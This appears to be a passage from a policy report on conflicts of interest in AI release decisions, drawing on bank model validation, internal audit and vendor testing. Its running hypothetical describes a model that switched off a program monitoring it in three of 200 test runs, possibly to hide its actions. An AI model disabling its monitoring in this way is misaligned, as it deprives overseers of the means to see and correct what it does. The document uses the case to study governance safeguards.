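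Most organisations use frontier models through products that other companies have built on them. Suppose a small software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The company's own managers decide when the tool is ready to sell. They gain from its sale much as a lab's executives gain from a launch, and they usually have no safety committee to answer to.

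The vendor may also know too little to judge. Kalkar and colleagues observe that companies deploying other developers' models rarely have the information needed to test them properly, such as how the developer trained the model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to share technical information with vendors that build on their models, but the vendors' customers have no similar claim on the developer.

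Independent tests of the underlying model shouldn't reassure an employer thinking of buying the hiring tool. Outside tests of frontier models concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and deception, and a model that is safe in those respects could still rank applicants unfairly. The vendor's instructions to the model and how recruiters use the rankings also affect the outcome. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, setting and use that the evaluator tested, and that a new version needs a fresh review. Otherwise, a vendor could advertise an approval that someone else had earned for a different purpose.

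Not every product needs an outside test. An employer might use a model to draft emails, where a mistake is usually easy to notice and correct. If the employer also uses the model to screen job applicants, rejected applicants may never learn that the model misjudged them.

A buyer who wants independent testing has few legal rights to it. The Illinois audit rule applies to large frontier developers, so it doesn't cover the vendor. Connecticut's new pilot scheme comes closer to covering vendors, because its evaluators will assess AI systems as well as models. The scheme is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as evidence in its defence if someone sues. That gives vendors a reason to take part and to hope for a lenient evaluator.

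Otherwise, the buyer has to negotiate with the vendor. Before signing a contract, an employer could ask for an independent test on job applicants like its own, the name of whoever chose and paid the tester, and notice whenever the underlying model changes. A large bank or government department can insist on these terms, but a single school or small firm will probably have to accept what the vendor tells it.

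Governments have the most bargaining power, and Brundage and colleagues want them to demand audits before buying AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence. US federal agencies must already ensure that the models they use are accurate and politically neutral. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* warns that agencies may rely on vendors' own evaluations to show this. Forum AI sells independent evaluations, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but an agency with no testers of its own would have little other evidence to use.

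Even a public auditor can struggle to get evidence from a vendor. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to extract data from the system it used. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to provide complete, credible data on time, which delayed later audits.

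## Separations a lab or vendor could adopt

An AI company could combine the remedies from medicine, auditing and aviation in many ways. A hypothetical release decision makes it easier to see what each remedy would change.

### A warning sign two weeks before launch

A lab plans to release a new model in two weeks. Its safety team has asked the model to repair faulty software 200 times while a logging program recorded its actions. In three runs, the model switched the logging program off. It may have been hiding what it did, or the program may have been interfering with the repair. The team thinks six more weeks of tests could settle the question, but the tests would delay the launch by a month. An engineer suggests instead training the model for three days to leave the logging program alone and launching on time.

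Saunders considers fixes like this unacceptable when the possible harm is catastrophic, because developers who don't understand a problem can't know how many similar ones the system has. But the fix would appeal to anyone who wanted to keep the launch date, and everyone who advises on this release or signs off on it owns shares in the lab.

Suppose the signer has $50 million in stock and a month's delay would lower the share price by 1%, a paper loss of $500,000. Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of hiding its actions, that a model doing so would have a 5% chance of causing a public disaster, and that the disaster would lower the share price by 30%. The signer's expected loss from launching on time is then only $75,000, which excludes the harm to everyone else. If a deceptive model instead had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the expected loss from launching would be $750,000,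 and the signer would do better financially by waiting.

If the lab only discloses the signer's stake, what the signer stands to lose by delaying or launching stays the same. The signer may worry more about how the decision will look, which could make them more cautious. But the experiments on advisers suggest that a signer who has disclosed a stake could also feel freer to launch, and staff who expect sceptical readers might describe the three runs as a minor logging fault. Customers would see the disclosure only after the model's release, and it might not mention the three runs.

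If the signer recuses themselves, the decision passes to the chief scientist, who owns $20 million in stock. Delay would cost the chief scientist $200,000, and launching on time would cost $30,000. Both sums are smaller than the signer's, but delay still costs nearly seven times as much as launching on time. If the chief scientist reports to the recused signer, choosing delay could also hurt the chief scientist's career.

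A lab could appoint an internal reviewer on a fixed salary, with no shares, whom only the board can dismiss. The reviewer would have no financial stake in the launch. The safety team's incentives would change too, because someone independent of the product managers would read its records. The signer could still overrule the reviewer and launch, but would have to explain why to the directors. The directors might accept a weak explanation if they own shares themselves or trust the signer more than the reviewer. The reviewer may also favor launching because they believe in the lab's mission or hesitate to hold up colleagues who have worked on the model for a year.

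Requiring an outside reviewer's approval would change the executives' incentives most. They could no longer launch a model just because they had convinced themselves it was safe, so they would have a reason to bring an awkward result to the reviewer months before the launch instead of days. But a reviewer whom the lab chose and pays will want more work from it, and one who gains nothing from a launch may refuse whenever there is any doubt. The lab could also keep using the model internally while it waits for approval.

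None of these arrangements helps if the person deciding never hears about the three runs. The safety team might attribute them to a software bug, much as Boeing's staff explained away questions about MCAS. A lab could reduce this risk by giving the reviewer direct access to all test records. It could also agree, before testing starts, that any unexplained attempt to disable monitoring goes to the reviewer.

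### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long employed internal reviewers, called validators, to check statistical models such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default. A model that makes losses look smaller lets a bank lend or trade more, so the people who use it have a reason to like it. For 15 years the main American standard for validators was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, regulates national banks.)

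The central idea of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people criticise a model and can get it changed. It depends on three conditions, and the invented lab could fail any of them:

| Condition | In a bank | How the invented lab could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Validators have no stake in whether the model passes | Everyone who advises on the release owns shares |
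| Competence | Validators understand the model and the business that uses it | An outside reviewer can't interpret the three runs |
| Influence | Validators can take problems to senior managers and get models changed | The signer can ignore a reviewer without telling the board |

SR 11-7 let developers do some of the validation themselves if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. A bank could show that its validators had influence by pointing to models it had changed because of their work. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model, or limit its use very tightly, until it had fixed them. The invented lab could similarly restrict its model's use by releasing it to only a few customers and not letting it run software on its own.

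American regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. But the quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators dropped the detail on separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers.

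The regulators do not claim to have found that structural separation failed. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. According to Orrick, one complaint was that the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the regulators intended, especially for small banks. The new text is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, does not cover generative AI, and carries no penalty for non-compliance. It also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation if the bank explains the model's limitations and adds suitable controls. An AI lab with a similar exception would probably treat most launches as urgent.

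Banks rarely publish their rejections, so there is little public evidence of how often validators stop a bad model. One well-known failure came in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared. Validators at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of a trading portfolio and brought it back under the bank's limit. The bank's inquiry found that the trading unit had pressed for quick approval, which may have made the validators more willing to overlook flaws. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year, though the model wasn't the only cause. The case shows that validators can give in to pressure for quick approval even when they work outside the unit that wants it.

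### An internal audit team

A validator checks a particular model, whereas an internal auditor checks whether the whole system of safety decisions works. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI labs set up a team of such auditors, independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board. Executives may tell directors what the directors seem to want to hear, and the auditors would tell the board how far to trust those reports.

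Schuett bases the proposal on the Three Lines Model, which many listed companies use. At an AI lab, the first line would be the people who build and sell the model, and they would be responsible for the model's risks. The second line, safety and compliance staff, would advise and challenge them. The third line would be internal auditors who take no part in building or running the model.

At the invented lab, auditors could check how the safety team chose its tests, and sit in on the discussion of the three runs to question a convenient interpretation. They could also check whether the lab was following its published safety policy in substance or only in form. An engineer who thought the lab was hiding the problem could report it to the auditors. Unlike an outside reviewer with a veto, the auditors could not stop the launch, so the board would have to act on their report.

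They would also struggle to finish in time. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid internal audit, which gives a limited opinion on one subject, takes six to eight weeks, and the lab launches in two weeks. Auditors would therefore be more useful before the final fortnight. They might discover, for example, that the lab had no rule about who decides when a test result is ambiguous.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger financial controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. These links may exist partly because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. Schuett also cites research on how hard it is for auditors to stay independent of senior managers, who often find informal ways to influence them. No frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit team when Schuett wrote, so there was no evidence from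 AI labs.

Good procedures can also hide bad practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had a documented process for managing risks and incidents but had left a known security flaw unpatched. An auditor who read only its policies might have been satisfied.

### Choosing among the levers

A lab doesn't have to copy any of these systems whole. It could adopt single changes, some of which have much better evidence behind them than others:

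| Lever | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity | The Gujarat experiment and the rules for auditors | Cash to replace stock; some candidates will say no |
| Appointment and dismissal | The Gujarat experiment and a laboratory market for auditors | A poor reviewer is harder to remove |
| Reporting line | Problems at Boeing; otherwise reasoning | Directors' time |
| Power to block | Mostly reasoning, plus testimony about OpenAI's committee | Delays to safe models |
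| Right to publish dissent | An experiment with side-by-side advice; otherwise reasoning | Possible leaks and less open discussion |
| Later checks on approvals | The Gujarat experiment and inspections of auditors | Record-keeping and expert time |

Because the Gujarat reforms came as a package, the support for each lever is weaker than the experiment's large effect suggests.

**Pay and equity.** The simplest design is a cash salary that directors set in advance, with no shares and no bonus for launches, revenue or approvals. The lab can afford this. Five reviewers on $2 million a year each would cost less than a thousandth of 1% of Anthropic's value when it went public. The reviewers would give up more than the lab, because they would miss any rise in the share price.

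Existing employees are harder to deal with because many can't sell all their stock at once. A lab could agree to buy a future signer's remaining stock at a fixed price, so that the signer would no longer gain or lose when the share price moved. This may be impractical for a founder with billions of dollars in stock, in which case someone else would have to sign.

Some companies might prefer to keep the equity and adjust bonuses for risk. American bank regulators expect pay to balance risk and reward, but they also recognise that aligning employees' interests with shareholders' is not always enough. *Recordkeeping Requirements under Incentive Compensation Guidance* explains that the government's protection of banks can make shareholders too willing to take risks. An AI company's shareholders may likewise accept too much risk when outsiders would bear most of the harm.

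But risk-adjusted bonuses are hard to design. When the Federal Reserve began reviewing incentive pay at large banks, no firm had a well-developed strategy for these adjustments, according to its *Other Reports to the Congress*. All the firms improved, though most still had work to do. Banks can at least measure many of their losses, whereas an AI lab would have to put a price on a catastrophe that has never happened. It would be easier to drop bonuses for the handful of people who sign off on safety.

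**Appointment and dismissal.** Protecting a reviewer's salary does little good if the chief executive can dismiss the reviewer. Directors or trustees without shares could appoint reviewers for a fixed term and remove them only with written reasons. The same protection should cover transfers and budget cuts, since Arthur Andersen removed Carl Bass from the Enron account without firing him. But a lab could then be stuck for years with a reviewer who is slow or mistaken.

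**Reporting line.** A new reporting line might exist only on paper, as at Boeing, if a product manager still sets the safety reviewer's workload and writes their appraisal. Under SR 11-7, separate reporting lines could support independence, but banks were supposed to judge independence by "actions and outcomes". At a lab, directors could meet the reviewer without executives present and ask what the safety team had refused to show the reviewer.

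**Power to block.** A lab that won't give a reviewer a permanent veto could let them impose a 30-day hold, after which the directors decide. In the invented case, the hold and the two weeks before launch would give the safety team just enough time for its six weeks of tests. This proposal rests on reasoning alone, and a reviewer might hesitate to use a power that annoyed their colleagues. If the lab agreed before testing that certain results would trigger a hold automatically, the reviewer would face less pressure.

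**Right to publish dissent.** Internal objections can work without publicity. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not address whether the company would release a system it had rated a critical risk. After Saunders and several colleagues objected, OpenAI added a commitment not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk. But many or all of those who spoke up have since left the company. A right to publish would give the next group's objections more weight. It would also give readers a second opinion to compare with the official one, and a second opinion helped listeners in one of the experiments by Cain and colleagues. To avoid leaks, a lab could let dissenters publish only their conclusion and send the evidence to the board or a regulator.

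**Later checks on approvals.** Banks back-test their models by comparing forecasts with what happened. A lab can't do this for the probability of a catastrophe, but signers could forecast smaller things, such as how often the new model will disable a monitoring tool in its first 90 days of use. If they make 20 separate forecasts and are 90% sure of each range, they should miss about two. Well-calibrated signers would miss six or more only about 1% of the time, so six misses would be a strong sign of overconfidence. If most of the misses made the model look too safe, the directors would have reason to suspect bias.

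Schuett suggests a quicker check, in which auditors use one set of test results to predict the next. If the predictions are poor, the lab has learned less about the model from the tests than it thought. Neither method would catch a signer who is right about common problems but wrong about rare, catastrophic ones.

### Objections to separation

**Lost expertise.** The people who understand a model best usually helped to build or test it. A lab could make them wait before reviewing that work, and Gomez and colleagues recommend such a cooling-off period for auditors who come from technical or safety teams. But if a new model comes out about every 110 days, a reviewer who waited a year would miss about three releases, and their knowledge would quickly go out of date. The ethics boards' rule may work better. The engineer who proposed the quick fix could explain how it works but would not help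 decide whether it is enough.

**Delay.** A one-month delay is more than a quarter of the usual gap between major models, so it could lose the lab much of its lead over competitors. A rushed launch can also be expensive. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The lab could probably reduce delay most easily by bringing reviewers in while it is still training the model. Reviewers would then see odd results months before launch, although they might also grow attached to the project.

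An outside reviewer could leak a model's design or instructions for misusing it. Gomez and colleagues describe a way to lower this risk, in which the company's head of audit sees the most sensitive material and outside specialists work from answers that the internal auditors have checked. The outsiders then depend on insiders for the evidence most likely to matter. Letting the outsiders inspect that evidence on the lab's premises, without taking copies, would be slower but would give them a better chance of finding what the insiders missed.

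**Shifted responsibility.** Executives might take less care if they could blame the reviewer for an accident. The lab can avoid this by requiring both of them to sign, as public companies do for their accounts. The reviewer would confirm that the evidence was good enough, and the executive would accept the remaining risk and confirm in writing that the reviewer had heard about every known warning sign. An executive who had hidden the three runs would then have signed a false statement. The requirement works only if somebody is willing to punish false statements.

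A reviewer on a fixed salary may refuse too many models, because they earn nothing extra for approving a safe one and may fear being blamed for an accident. But a reviewer who blocked most safe models would soon lose the lab's cooperation.

Paying reviewers for approvals would bring back the original conflict, so the lab has to address the problem through procedure. It could require reviewers to give written reasons, name the evidence that would change their minds, and decide by a set date. Directors could then compare refusals with approvals, though they would learn less from refusals because nobody finds out what an unreleased model would have done. If the lab later releases a refused model with new safeguards, the model's record is still hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have prevented harm.

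### What a small vendor could afford

Suppose a company with 15 staff sells an applicant-ranking tool. It can't pay for an audit department, and all its managers may be founders with large stakes. Separation inside the company is then close to impossible, so it would do better to spend its money on a few days of outside help.

A vendor should first consider what harm its tool could do. In its new framework for assessing banks' use of AI, the OCC (2026) tells examiners that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but a software vendor could apply the same test. A careful colleague may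 be enough to review a tool that drafts emails, but a tool that rejects applicants needs a reviewer who doesn't profit from its sale.

That person could be a specialist on a flat daily fee. Ten days at $1,500 would cost $15,000 per major release, which is a lot for a small company but far less than a full-time reviewer would cost. A customer or an outside director could choose the specialist, so that the founders couldn't hire the most agreeable one. Several employers that use the same tool could share the cost of testing it.

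Some measures cost almost nothing. The founders could write down before testing what result would stop the release, keep the person who runs the tests off sales commission, and give customers a way to report mistakes to someone other than the salesperson. But the founders can break their own rules when money is short. Breaking them would cost more if the contract let customers leave without penalty when the vendor skips a promised test.

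The vendor also relies on a model it can't fully inspect, as small banks often do. Under SR 11-7, these banks didn't need their own model developers but still had to make sure that a bought model suited its purpose. The 2026 guidance recommends comparing a bought model's outputs with real outcomes, even if the seller won't reveal how the model works. A hiring vendor could have experienced recruiters assess a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's rankings, then investigate any large differences.

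A vendor can do more of its own auditing as it grows. Gomez and colleagues report that Monzo, a British online bank, used an outside firm for all its internal auditing in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and did most of it itself by 2024.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A company that adopts none of these separations can still publish a much better disclosure than "our staff own shares". For the invented release, it might read:

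> Our chief executive approved this release. She owns about $50 million of our stock, which is most of her wealth, and has no bonus tied to the launch. Two advisers who supported the release own $5–10 million of stock each. A third, who owns about $2 million, recommended waiting. In three of 200 tests, the model switched off a program that was recording it, and we do not know why. We trained it to stop doing this but did not run the six weeks of further tests that our safety team proposed. We chose and paid the outside reviewer, who did not see the records of those three runs.

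The size of each stake matters because "a financial interest" could mean $5,000 or $50 million. The stake's share of the person's wealth also matters, as it did in the FDA's opioid-committee waiver. Reporting ranges instead of exact amounts would protect some privacy. The statement should also include holdings in suppliers and customers, and if someone declines to answer, it should say so beside their name.

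A reader would probably learn more from the sentences about the three runs and the missing tests than from any of the share values. A customer could ask the lab about them, and an expert could use them to judge whether the training was likely to have fixed the problem. The lab could leave out details that would help people misuse the model, provided it said that it had left them out.

The company secretary could prepare the statement from the share register and test records, so it wouldn't depend on the signer's memory or honesty. Directors should receive it before the decision, when they can still ask for the six weeks of tests. The signer would also know in advance what the public would read. If the lab was too embarrassed to publish "We do not know why", it would have a reason to find out before launching.
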